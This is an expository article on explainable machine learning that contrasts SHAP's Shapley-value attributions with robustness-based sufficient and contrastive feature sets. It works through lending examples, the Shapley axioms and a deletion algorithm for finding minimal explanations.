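# SHAP and robustness-based importance as two measures of which inputs mattered to a model's prediction

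## Two questions about why a model gave its output

SHAP and robustness-based importance are two approaches to working out which inputs mattered to a machine-learning model's output. Both belong to explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to give people a usable account of how models reach their results. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in a 2017 paper, is the most widely used method of its kind. It assigns each input a number using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Robustness-based importance is a looser family of methods, in which an input matters if keeping it fixed protects the output from change or if altering it can change the output. The two approaches can disagree about the same output of the same model, largely because they answer different questions.

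A model here is a function that a computer has fitted to past data. It takes a list of features, which are input variables such as a person's income or the brightness of one pixel, and returns a prediction. In regression the prediction is a quantity, such as the price of a house. In classification it is one of a fixed list of classes, such as "will default" and "will repay". Most classifiers first compute a score, often an estimated probability, and use it to choose the class. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) point out in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that a decision is a further step. A lender may weigh the estimated probability of default against costs and benefits, and may lend to a fairly risky applicant if the interest rate is high enough, so an explanation of the score does not necessarily explain the decision.

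### One refusal, two answers

When a lender's system refuses a loan to an applicant whose estimated probability of default is above average, one can ask how much each input moved that estimate away from the average. Fernández-Loría and colleagues ran SHAP on such an applicant, using real credit data. SHAP attributed an increase of roughly 2.5% in the estimated probability of default to the loan amount, and assigned a contribution to every other feature as well. These contributions account for the estimate, but the applicant can't tell from them whether a smaller loan would have been approved.

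One can also ask which inputs must stay the same for the refusal to stand. The same study approached this from the opposite side, looking for sets of features that turn the refusal into an approval when their actual values are replaced with averages. It kept only sets in which every feature was needed for the change. Three such sets for this applicant are the loan amount alone, the annual income alone, and the two fields for the upper and lower ends of the applicant's FICO credit score together. So for the refusal to survive every such replacement of the remaining features, the loan amount, the income, and at least one of the two credit-score fields must keep their actual values.

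An artificial example from the same paper shows more clearly how much the two kinds of answer can differ. Three features, A, B and C, each have the value 1, and 0 means that a feature is absent. The score is A + B + 10AC + 10BC, which comes to 22, and the system gives a positive decision whenever the score is at least 1. SHAP assigns 6 to A, 6 to B and 10 to C, which ranks C as the most important feature even though it has no influence on the decision. If either A or B is present, the score reaches the threshold without C, and if both are absent, the score is 0 with or without C.

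One possible fix is to apply SHAP to the decision instead of the score. The weights then become 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which is right about C. But Fernández-Loría and colleagues also consider a system whose score is A times B, with the same threshold, and the weights for its decision are again 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The first system's decision changes only if both A and B are removed, whereas removing either one changes the second system's decision. The weights are therefore the same even though different inputs would have to stay the same to preserve each decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues do not consider this a defect in SHAP, since nobody designed importance weights to explain decisions. Their constructed examples with three features show that the two measures can diverge, but not how often they do in practice.

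Recent surveys treat the distinction as basic. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) classify Shapley-based methods as feature attribution, which concerns how much each feature contributed, and methods that look for facts that guarantee or flip a prediction as feature-subset explanations. Both kinds involve a comparison, as do the explanations people give each other. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites Tim Miller's review of the social sciences, which found that human explanations take the form "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is something that did not happen. For the lender's applicant, Q can be an ordinary score or an approval.

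Both questions also concern a single applicant. Researchers call an explanation local when it accounts for one prediction and global when it describes a model's behaviour across a whole dataset. SHAP values and robustness-based explanations are, in their basic form, local. Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that in many credit-scoring applications, banking regulators require models that people can comprehend as a whole. But a comprehensible model does not necessarily make each decision easy to explain.

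### What happens to a feature that is taken away

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so an investigator cannot test whether a feature mattered simply by removing it. A model trained on twelve features, for example, needs twelve values to produce an output. The investigator has to substitute another value for the one removed, and the choice of substitute partly determines how important the feature appears to be.

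*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identified 26 explanation methods, including SHAP, that work by simulating the removal of features. Some of these methods substitute zero or a default value such as a grey pixel. Others blur part of an image, train separate models on fewer features, or draw replacement values from data and average the resulting outputs. The paper defines each method by how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it examines (such as the predicted probability or the error), and how it summarises the results. Calling income "the most important feature" has no definite meaning until these three choices are made.

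A fixed substitute value can introduce bias. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) describes how this happens with image models. If an investigator removes pixels by painting them black, pixels that were already black do not change, so removing them has no effect on the output. This favours bright pixels for a reason unrelated to the model. According to the paper, explanations that do well on such a test often leave out important dark objects, such as a dark-coloured dog.

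In lending, the same choice is about whom to compare the applicant with. *The Explanation Game* (2019) examines a rejected application that scored 0.28. When the comparison group shrinks from all applications to accepted ones, the number of recently opened accounts still has the highest attribution, but credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio all get significantly larger attributions. Someone who had seen only the broader comparison could have concluded that these three were unimportant to the rejection.

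The leading reason can also change with the comparison group. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) uses simulated credit-bureau records to study a declined applicant who had a recent serious delinquency (a payment long overdue) and was using 53 percent of the available revolving credit. Compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, the applicant's delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores. The paper then compares the applicant with passing applicants who had more similar delinquency histories and used 27 percent of their revolving credit on average. Revolving credit use now contributed most, although the model and the applicant's record were the same.

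American law allows this variation. The official interpretations of Regulation B, the federal rule that covers the reasons a creditor gives for refusing credit, describe comparisons with applicants at or slightly above the passing score and with all applicants. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) reports another common practice, which is to compare the declined applicant with a point at or near the maximum of every predictor, a standard that presumably few real borrowers meet.

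### Small changes that alter the output

In robustness-based methods, the investigator specifies a set of altered inputs and checks whether any of them changes the prediction. The idea comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ only slightly from an ordinary one but produce a different output, usually because someone searched for such a change. Security researchers study adversarial examples as a weakness of models. Hsieh and colleagues use them to measure importance, on the assumption that adversarial changes to irrelevant features should have little effect, while changes to relevant features should alter the prediction easily. On an image of the digit 2, this can make blank background pixels important, since filling in some of them would turn the digit into a 0, an 8 or a 9. A method that removes pixels by painting them black would give those pixels no importance,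 because they are already black.

The perturbation region is the set of altered inputs that the investigator considers. It might contain every input within some distance of the original, usually written ε (epsilon), or it might be the entire input space.

To illustrate the perturbation region, suppose a model sees only an applicant's yearly income and debt, and refuses the loan whenever the income is less than twice the debt. On a graph with income on the horizontal axis and debt on the vertical axis, a straight line through the origin separates the refusals above it from the approvals below. An applicant with an income of $30,000 and debts of $20,000 is a point above the line. The perturbation region is a square centered on this point, within which each amount can change by up to the same sum in either direction. Every point in the square on the approval side of the line is an adversarial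 example.

If income and debt can each move by up to $3,000, the whole square lies above the line and the refusal stands. At $4,000, one corner crosses the line, where an income of $34,000 with debts of $16,000 brings approval. Neither change is enough alone, so holding either feature fixed secures the refusal. At $6,000, a fall in debt alone can bring approval but a rise in income alone cannot, so the refusal is secure if debt is held fixed, even if income varies. At $12,000, either change alone can bring approval, so both features must be held fixed. Features that secure the prediction when held fixed form a sufficient set. Which sets are sufficient depends here on the size of the square, even though the applicant and the model stay the same.

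This drawing doesn't show where other applicants lie. SHAP needs that information because it draws replacement values from a sample of cases and averages over them, so common values weigh more than rare ones. But a single point inside the square on the wrong side of the line breaks the square's guarantee, even if hardly any real applicant resembles that point.

### Robustness of the prediction and stability of the explanation

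The word "robustness" has another meaning in this field, and the two are easy to confuse. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mishra, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) defines an explanation method as robust if its explanations stay the same, or similar, when the input, the model or the method's settings change slightly. Authors have called this property robustness, sensitivity and stability, without much agreement; "stability" is the least ambiguous term.

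Stability matters to people who act on explanations. Mishra and colleagues describe a loan applicant who learns that an extra 10,000 in income would have secured the loan. By the time the applicant earns it and applies again, the lender has retrained the model, and the advice may no longer hold. They also report experiments by David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola in which SHAP and LIME, another popular attribution method, were considerably less stable under small changes to the input than methods based on a neural network's gradients.

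Tests of explanation stability use only altered inputs that leave the prediction the same, or nearly the same, and check whether the explanation changes. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) does this for tabular data and scores stability from 0 to 1. Robustness-based importance instead measures changes in the prediction and uses them to build the explanation. Even specialists conflate the two. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) discusses the work of Hsieh and colleagues as research on the robustness of explanation methods, alongside studies of how fragile explanations are.

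A robustness-based explanation can itself be unstable, because a small change in an input can change the explanation without changing the prediction. For example, the model refuses two applicants who both owe $20,000, one earning $33,900 and the other $34,100. If each amount can move by $6,000, as in the earlier square, holding the first applicant's debt fixed guarantees refusal, because income can rise only to $39,900. The second applicant's income can reach $40,100, which is more than twice the debt, so the explanation must include both debt and income.

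The two camps disagree about whether importance should reflect a feature's average effect or the worst effect a change could have, and about which altered inputs to include in the comparison. They also disagree about what anyone can compute with a guarantee, and how an applicant, an engineer or an auditor can use the answer.

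## The case for SHAP as a fair division of a prediction

The case for SHAP starts with the problem of how people who earn money together should divide it. Cooperative game theory describes this problem with a set of players and a value function, v, that gives every coalition a number. A coalition is any subset of the players, from nobody to everybody, and its number is the amount its members can earn together. In SHAP, the players are features. *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) describes a coalition as a set of features whose values are already known, and its number as what the model can predict from them. The amount to divide is the gap between the prediction for one case and the average prediction.

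### Averaging over orders of arrival

Paying each player their marginal contribution, the amount the group would lose without them, can take more money than the group earns. *The Shapley Value*, a set of game theory course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the example of a group that earns one dollar if everyone takes part and nothing if anyone stays away. Each player's marginal contribution is then the whole dollar, but the group has only one dollar to share.

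The mathematician Lloyd Shapley got round this by imagining that the players arrive one at a time. Each receives the amount by which the total rises on their arrival, and the Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. For a player i in a set N of n players, the formula is:

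$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not include player i. The square brackets hold the marginal contribution, which is the coalition's number after i joins minus its number before. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the players who come before, (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those who come after, and n! orders altogether. With three players, joining nobody has a weight of 1/3, joining just one of the others has a weight of 1/6 for each of the two, and joining both has a weight of 1/3.

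Suppose a lender's model gives applicants risk scores that average 10. If we hold one applicant's income at its actual value and let debt vary, the average score is 30. If we hold debt and let income vary, it is 20. If we hold both, the score is 60, the model's prediction for this applicant. With income as feature 1 and debt as feature 2, v(none) = 10, v(1) = 30, v(2) = 20 and v(both) = 60. The two features can be added in only two orders.

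| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| Debt, then income | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The Shapley values are 30 for income and 20 for debt, and they sum to 50, the gap between 60 and 10. Income alone raises the score by 20 and debt alone raises it by 10, so adding these effects would bring the score to 40. The remaining 20 points come from the interaction between the features, which appears only when both are at their actual values. The Shapley value splits these points equally, 10 to each feature.

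### Four axioms and the one rule that satisfies them

Averaging over orders is one of several reasonable ways to divide a prediction. The Shapley value is special because it is provably the only rule that satisfies four axioms, which Biccari and colleagues list as efficiency, symmetry, dummy player (also called null player) and additivity.

Efficiency means that the shares add up to the whole payoff. For a model, the attributions therefore sum to the prediction minus the average prediction. Symmetry means that two players who would add the same amount to every coalition receive the same share. Two such features therefore receive equal attributions, regardless of their names or positions in the data table.

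Under the null player axiom, a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing, so a feature that never changes the value function has an attribution of zero. Under additivity, when a game is the sum of other games, a player's share in it must equal the sum of that player's shares in the separate games. This suits models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees, because each feature's attribution for the whole model is the sum of its attributions for the trees.

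Some models have several outputs, such as a score for each of five diseases. Biccari and colleagues prove that any rule satisfying the four axioms must divide each output separately, rather than produce a single set of attributions for all of them. People already use SHAP this way with such models.

The worked example shows why no other rule will do. Subtracting 10 from all four numbers makes the empty coalition worth zero, as game theorists usually require, without changing any marginal contribution. Income alone is now worth 20, debt alone 10, and the two together 50. This game is the sum of three simpler ones:

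- a game that pays 20 to any coalition containing income;
- a game that pays 10 to any coalition containing debt;
- a game that pays 20 only to a coalition containing both.

In the game whose value depends only on income, debt is a null player and gets nothing, so by efficiency income gets all 20. By the same reasoning, debt gets all 10 in the game whose value depends only on debt. In the game that has a nonzero value only when both are present, income and debt are symmetric, so they get 10 each. By additivity, income's total must be 20 + 10 = 30 and debt's must be 10 + 10 = 20.

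The argument works for any number of players, because every game can be written in exactly one way as a sum of simpler games, each of which assigns a fixed value, possibly negative, to coalitions that contain a particular group and zero to all others. In each simpler game, the axioms require an equal split within the group and nothing for anyone outside it. Averaging over orders satisfies all four axioms, so it is the only rule that does.

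The result does not depend on additivity, the axiom that looks least like a principle of fairness. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity* (Young, 1982) derives the same rule from other conditions. One is that a player who makes the same marginal contributions in two games must receive the same share in both, whatever the other players do. An investigator who cares about only one game also need not apply the axioms to every conceivable game. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) proves that it is enough to apply them to that game, its subgames (the same game restricted to some of the players) and the games that result from adding and subtracting these.

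### From Shapley's game to Lundberg and Lee's

*A value for n-person games* (1953) addressed a problem within game theory. Shapley noted that the theory assumes people can put a value on every prospect they face, and that having to play a game should count as one such prospect. His value measured what a player could expect from taking part. He used three axioms, which are equivalent to the modern four because one of them combines efficiency and the null player axiom, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*. He also named the assumptions he had inherited from earlier theory, including that players can transfer their winnings among themselves and that the value function adequately represents the game.

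SHAP keeps Shapley's formula for dividing the payoff but defines the value function, v(S), differently. In the 1967 paper, v(S) is the amount that the members of S can "assuredly win" whatever the other players do, so it is a guarantee. In SHAP, it is an average over the values that the absent features might take, and an average can hide the bad cases that a guarantee has to cover.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko treated the features of a single classification as players in a game well before SHAP, in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010). Because the number of coalitions doubles with every added feature, they estimated the shares from a sample. Their later paper, *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (2013), extended the method to regression. Their main argument for it was that it alters every subset of features,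 and so accounts for interactions and redundancy. If either of two features is enough to keep a score high, changing one at a time doesn't show that either matters. For an additive model, in which each feature contributes separately, the method gives the same answer as the standard tools for such models.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on this work. Their starting point was to treat an explanation as a model in its own right, a simple one that stands in for the complex one near a single input. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0). The explanation starts from a base number, φ₀, and adds one fixed amount, φᵢ, for each feature that is present:

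$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z'_i$$

Here M is the number of features and z′ is the list of ones and zeros. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods produce explanations of this form. Three already used Shapley values. The other three are LIME, which fits a weighted linear model to the outputs for altered copies of the input, and DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit backwards through the layers of a neural network.

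Lundberg and Lee then stated three properties that an explanation of this form should have. Local accuracy means that the base number and the attributions add up to the model's actual output, so it serves the same purpose as efficiency. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input receives no attribution. This is largely a technical condition that they needed to apply the game-theory proofs to their setting, and all six methods already met it. Consistency means that if a feature's marginal contribution is at least as large in a new model as in the old one, whichever other features are present, its attribution must not fall. This property comes from Young's work, and with it Lundberg and Lee did not need to assume additivity.

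Only the Shapley values have all three properties, so any other method of this form must violate local accuracy or consistency. A method that violates consistency can mislead an engineer, who might change a model to rely more on income and then see income's attribution go down. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) finds this fault in the Saabas method, which was until then the only way to attribute single predictions of tree models.

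SHAP defines the value function v(S) as E[f(z) | z_S = x_S], the expected output of the model f given that the features in S have their values from the input x. This is the average prediction when no features are known and the prediction for x when all of them are. The 2017 paper also introduced faster ways of estimating the resulting Shapley values, including KernelSHAP, which works with any model.

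The six methods the paper unifies share a form, but they do not generally give the same numbers. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual settings do not recover the Shapley values. They claim that the other methods should be seen as approximations to SHAP, and this claim is only as persuasive as the three properties.

### What the defenders can claim

SHAP's attributions are easy to check and use because they add up. If a risk score is 50 points above average, the features' shares sum to 50. Each share has a sign as well as a size, so the applicant can see that a long credit history lowered the score by 5 while debt raised it by 20. The definition refers only to the model's outputs, so SHAP can explain a regression, a set of decision trees or a neural network in the same way.

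SHAP extends a familiar way of interpreting linear models. If a model's output is a weighted sum of independent features, the SHAP value of a feature is its weight times the difference between its actual and average values. Suppose a model adds half a point for every $1,000 of debt. If the average debt is $12,000, an applicant who owes $20,000 gets 4 points from debt. Slides on machine learning and economics published by the European Central Bank (ECB, 2021) explain to economists that linear regression already splits each prediction into one part per variable, and that the Shapley decomposition does the same for models without coefficients.

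The linear case also shows that SHAP explains a prediction by comparing it with a typical case, much as people do when they explain things to each other. The 4 points reflect how this applicant's debt differs from a typical applicant's, while the weight of half a point measures how strongly the model responds to debt in general.

Defenders can also argue that without axioms, the choice of attribution method is arbitrary. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A user with conflicting rankings needs a reason to prefer one, and a uniqueness theorem is a better reason than habit. But the theorem helps only users who accept its axioms, and Sarpong and Commey regard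 the choice between methods as largely a choice of which axioms to keep.

Lundberg and Lee also offered some evidence from people. They asked participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to assign credit in two invented situations. Thirty people answered one and 52 answered the other. One involved a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has a fever or a cough but not both, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. The other involved three men who together earn a dollar for each question that the top scorer gets right. They get 5, 4 and 0 right, so they earn $5. The participants' most common answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

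One referee of *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) was not convinced that this made SHAP a superior form of explanation. In the reviews published by NeurIPS, the referee called the claim contentious and wrote that the examples had been chosen to favour SHAP. The referee gave a counterexample from image recognition, in which a neural network unit gives a positive output when it detects a certain pattern and zero otherwise. The unit outputs zero when it is shown random noise. A person might say that no pixel mattered, but SHAP may give positive values to pixels that happen to resemble the pattern and negative values to the rest. The referee still recommended accepting the paper, and later added that the concerns had been addressed.

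### From fair shares to importance

A more basic limitation of the experiment is that participants divided credit, which is the task the Shapley value was designed for. Their agreement with SHAP is therefore evidence that it divides credit in a way people find fair, but weaker evidence that the shares measure importance in any other sense.

The same two examples show the difference. For the three men, the Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The man with four correct answers gets $2, although the group would have earned $5 without him. For the patient with both symptoms, whichever symptom is added first adds 5 and the other subtracts 3, so each has an average contribution, or Shapley value, of +1. Curing either one would raise the score from 2 to 5, so someone who read "+1 for the cough" as advice to treat the cough would make the score worse. But dividing the 2 points equally is hard to fault,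 because the two symptoms are symmetric.

Economics gives a reason to pay people whom a group could do without, but that reason does not apply to features. Shapley's 1967 paper describes a market in which a pair of gloves sells for $1 and a single glove is worthless. With three owners of right gloves and two of left gloves, each right-glove owner has a value of about 23 cents and each left-glove owner 65 cents. Under pure competition, the surplus of right gloves would push their price to zero. Shapley explains that the value gives the right-glove owners some credit for their bargaining power, because right gloves would become scarcer than left gloves if two of the three owners withdrew from the market. Features have no such bargaining power, because they cannot choose to withdraw from a model. The best alternative defence is that when two features carry the same information, giving all the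 credit to one of them would be arbitrary.

Splitting interactions equally raises a similar difficulty. In the lender's example, 20 points depended on income and debt together, and the axioms assigned 10 to each. Suppose instead that v(1) is 40 and v(2) is 30, while v(none) is still 10 and v(both) is still 60. Income then adds 30 and debt adds 20 in either order, so the Shapley values are again 30 and 20, but there is no interaction. An applicant cannot tell from the attributions alone which case applies, even though income on its own adds 20 points in the first and 30 in the second.

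This argument assumes a value function, and the axioms don't determine which one to use. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, by SHAP critics Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), states that the Shapley values are unique for a given value function, and that each value function has its own set. A different way of filling in absent features might leave the average score at 10 and the applicant's score at 60 but raise v(2) from 20 to 40. Income would then add 20 in either order and debt 30, which reverses their ranking. Both divisions satisfy efficiency, symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity.

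Sarpong and Commey consider the value function often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. *The Explanation Game* likewise criticizes earlier work for stressing the axioms while giving little justification for the games it used. The paper warns that SHAP's formulation can give substantial attributions to features that play no role in the model. This doesn't violate the null player axiom, because the axiom applies to the game rather than to the model. If a model uses only debt, and people with high incomes tend to have large debts, then learning a person's income changes the expected score. Income is therefore not a null player in a game built on such expectations.

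If someone has a reason to compare a prediction with a particular average, the uniqueness theorem shows that there is exactly one way to divide the difference among the features that meets the axioms. This is a narrower claim than "SHAP measures importance". A feature's share may not contain enough information about the model to show what would change the prediction or what would keep it the same.

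### How widely people use SHAP

Supporters and critics of SHAP agree that it is the leading method. Biccari and colleagues call it a reference framework, and Létoffé and colleagues, who consider it flawed, describe its use as ubiquitous. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) call Shapley values the de facto standard for tabular data, which is data in rows and columns, such as loan applications or medical records. In March 2026, the ranking service Paper Digest placed Lundberg and Lee's paper second among the most influential from NeurIPS 2017. A copy of the paper's abstract on a personal website lists 32,532 citations, which is best treated as a rough figure.

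Lundberg and Lee helped SHAP by releasing their code with the paper. Users can choose between versions such as KernelSHAP, which works for any model, and TreeSHAP, which works for models built from decision trees. A drawback of this variety is that tools with similar names can use different value functions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight formulations that differ in what they substitute for absent features.

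In finance, the same team, several of whose members work for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested these formulations on public credit data and in a sandboxed system connected to real fraud-review operations. The credit studies by Fernández-Loría and by Sudjianto and their colleagues also use Shapley values or respond to them. In biomedical research, Biccari and colleagues apply SHAP to models that predict several related health measures at once, where researchers want to compare the attributions with what they know of physiology. These examples show that SHAP is well established in research and in some commercial systems, but not how many patients or loan applicants ever see a SHAP value.

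SHAP is less dominant for large language models. These use the transformer architecture, in which numerical "attention weights" govern how information passes between tokens, the words or word fragments that make up a text. Biccari and colleagues report that researchers frequently read the importance of tokens directly from these weights. The weights can be a poor guide to importance, since in one study they cite, removing tokens with high attention did not always change the output much. But the weights are available once the model has run, whereas exact Shapley values require the output for every coalition. A table with 12 features has 4,096 coalitions, while a prompt of 100 tokens has about 10³⁰ if each token counts as a feature.

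Text also makes the value function harder to specify. An average income can replace a missing income, but there is no average word, and Sarpong and Commey mention a paraphrase of the whole sentence as one possible reference. A language model also computes a score for every token that could come next, and by Biccari and colleagues' theorem, each score needs its own division. Researchers still use the approach for large models, however. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025), a study of models that process video, adopts local accuracy, missingness and consistency as Lundberg and Lee stated them, together with the theorem that only Shapley values satisfy all three.

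## The case for robustness-based importance as what keeps a prediction fixed

SHAP's value function is an average, whereas a sufficient set of inputs guarantees that the prediction stays the same throughout the perturbation region. Researchers in logic-based explainability translate a trained model into logical formulas and use automated solvers to prove statements about it. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) dates the modern version of this approach to 2018 and 2019.

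### Sets that fix a prediction and sets that can change it

Let v be the input whose prediction we want to explain, R the perturbation region around it, and κ(x) the class that the model predicts for an input x. A set of features S is sufficient if:

$$\forall x\in R:\quad \bigl(x_i=v_i \text{ for every } i\in S\bigr)\;\Rightarrow\;\kappa(x)=\kappa(v)$$

A set of features S is sufficient if every input in the region that agrees with v on the features in S gets the same prediction as v. The set of all features is always sufficient, because only v itself agrees with v on all of them, so we want to know how many features we can leave out. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any of its features would make it insufficient. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) lists abductive explanations, prime implicants and sufficient reasons as names for such sets.

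A set of features Y can change the prediction if:

$$\exists x\in R:\quad \bigl(x_i=v_i \text{ for every } i\notin Y\bigr)\;\wedge\;\kappa(x)\neq\kappa(v)$$

A contrastive set is a minimal set of features Y such that at least one input in the region differs from v only on features in Y and gets a different prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, write that minimal sufficient sets answer a "Why?" question and contrastive sets answer a "Why not?" question.

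Changing the features in Y can change the prediction exactly when the features outside Y are not sufficient. Both properties still hold when we add features to the set, because fixing more features leaves fewer inputs that could change the prediction, and freeing more features leaves more.

A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. Marques-Silva also calls a feature necessary if it belongs to every minimal sufficient set.

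In regression, almost any change to an input moves the output a little, so Marques-Silva treats two outputs as the same if they differ by at most a tolerance, δ (delta). If ρ(x) is the model's output for x, the condition κ(x) = κ(v) becomes |ρ(x) − ρ(v)| ≤ δ.

The choice of δ can change which features are relevant. Marques-Silva uses a small regression tree in which x₁ and x₂ can be 0 or 1, and x₃ can be 0, 1 or 2. The output is 0.5 whenever x₁ is 1. When x₁ is 0, the output is 4.5 at x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1, 2.25 at x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 1, and 0 otherwise. The input to explain is (1, 1, 2), where the output is 0.5.

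If δ is below 0.5, every other output counts as a change, and x₁ is the only relevant feature. If δ is 2, only 4.5 counts as a change, and reaching it requires altering all three features. Fixing any one of them prevents this, so the looser tolerance makes all three relevant. Marques-Silva sets δ at 0.5 and reports x₁ as the only relevant feature, but this result requires a slightly smaller δ because 0 and 0.5 differ by exactly 0.5.

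### What an adversarial example changes

If an input in the region gets a different prediction from the one v gets, the features on which it differs from v can change the prediction, so they include at least one contrastive set. Conversely, for every contrastive set there is an adversarial example that differs from v in exactly the set's features. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) expresses this using the Hamming distance, the number of features that differ between two inputs. If a contrastive set has three features, there is an adversarial example at a Hamming distance of three from v.

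An adversarial example may also change features that it did not need to. The lender's applicant from the earlier example needs an income of at least twice the debt. If each feature can change by up to $6,000, raising the income from $30,000 to $36,000 and cutting the debt from $20,000 to $14,000 brings approval. But cutting the debt is enough on its own, so the contrastive set contains only debt.

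### Why minimal sufficient sets and contrastive sets always overlap

Every minimal sufficient set shares at least one feature with every contrastive set. Suppose a sufficient set S shared no feature with some contrastive set Y. A permitted change to the features in Y alone would alter the prediction. But that change would leave every feature in S at its actual value, so S would not be sufficient.

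Conversely, any set H that shares a feature with every contrastive set is sufficient. If H were not sufficient, some input in the region would agree with v on H and still get a different prediction. The features on which that input differs from v would all lie outside H, and they would include a contrastive set. H would then share no feature with that contrastive set, which contradicts the assumption. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive set.

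The same relationship holds with the roles exchanged. If Y shares a feature with every minimal sufficient set, the features outside Y contain none of those sets. They are therefore not sufficient, so changing the features in Y can change the prediction. The contrastive sets are exactly the minimal sets that overlap with every minimal sufficient set.

It follows that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some contrastive set, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states. A feature is in a minimal sufficient set only because some contrastive set contains it and none of the sufficient set's other members. Relevance therefore means the same thing whether we define it by what fixes a prediction or by what changes it.

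*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) set out this duality for machine-learning models. Huang and Marques-Silva trace it to Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis, which is about finding the components whose failure would explain a machine's malfunction.

### Finding a minimal sufficient set by deletion

The deletion algorithm finds one minimal sufficient set by going through the features once, without testing every subset. It uses a verifier as an oracle to check whether any input in the region can change the prediction while the fixed features keep their actual values. Huang and Marques-Silva adapted the algorithm from a method for locating conflicting constraints in linear programs.

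1. Fix every feature at its actual value.
2. Free one feature and ask the verifier whether the prediction can now change.
3. If it can, fix the feature again. If it cannot, leave the feature free.
4. Do the same for each remaining feature in turn.

The features still fixed at the end form a minimal sufficient set. The set is sufficient because the algorithm frees a feature only if the prediction still can't change. It is minimal because freeing any one of its features would let the prediction change. This was already true when the algorithm tested that feature, with the rest of the set and possibly other features fixed, so it is still true when only the rest of the set is fixed. A model with 12 features needs only 12 queries.

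If the verifier runs out of time before it finds an answer, Huang and Marques-Silva keep the feature fixed, as if the prediction could change. The final set is still sufficient, but it may include unnecessary features.

For example, a majority-vote model takes three features, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if at least two of them are 1. The input is (1, 1, 1), and the perturbation region contains all eight possible inputs. The algorithm tests the features in numerical order.

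| Feature tested | Features held fixed | Can the output change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | No, two votes for 1 remain | Leave 1 free |
| 2 | 3 | Yes, at (0, 0, 1) | Fix 2 again |
| 3 | 2 | Yes, at (0, 1, 0) | Fix 3 again |

The result is the set {2, 3}. Starting the algorithm with feature 2 instead gives {1, 3}, and starting with feature 3 gives {1, 2}. All three sets are correct explanations because any two votes for 1 guarantee the outcome.

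The contrastive sets are the same three pairs, because changing the outcome takes two votes. Any two of these pairs share a feature, as the duality requires. A single feature is not sufficient, because the other two form a contrastive pair that does not include it. All three features are relevant, and none is necessary.

If all eight inputs are equally likely, SHAP gives each feature 1/6, an equal share of the gap between the output of 1 and the average output of 1/2. Another model outputs 1 when an odd number of features are 1. At (1, 1, 1) it has the same output, the same average and, by symmetry, the same SHAP values. But changing any single feature changes this model's output, so all three must stay fixed. As with the two scoring systems that Fernández-Loría and colleagues compared, SHAP values do not distinguish the two models.

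### The whole input space or a limited distance

The first versions of these definitions used the whole input space as the perturbation region. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) still does so for neural networks, letting each free feature take any value between its lower and upper limits. A sufficient set is then a rule about the model. Any applicant with the same values for those features gets the same prediction, whatever the values of their other features.

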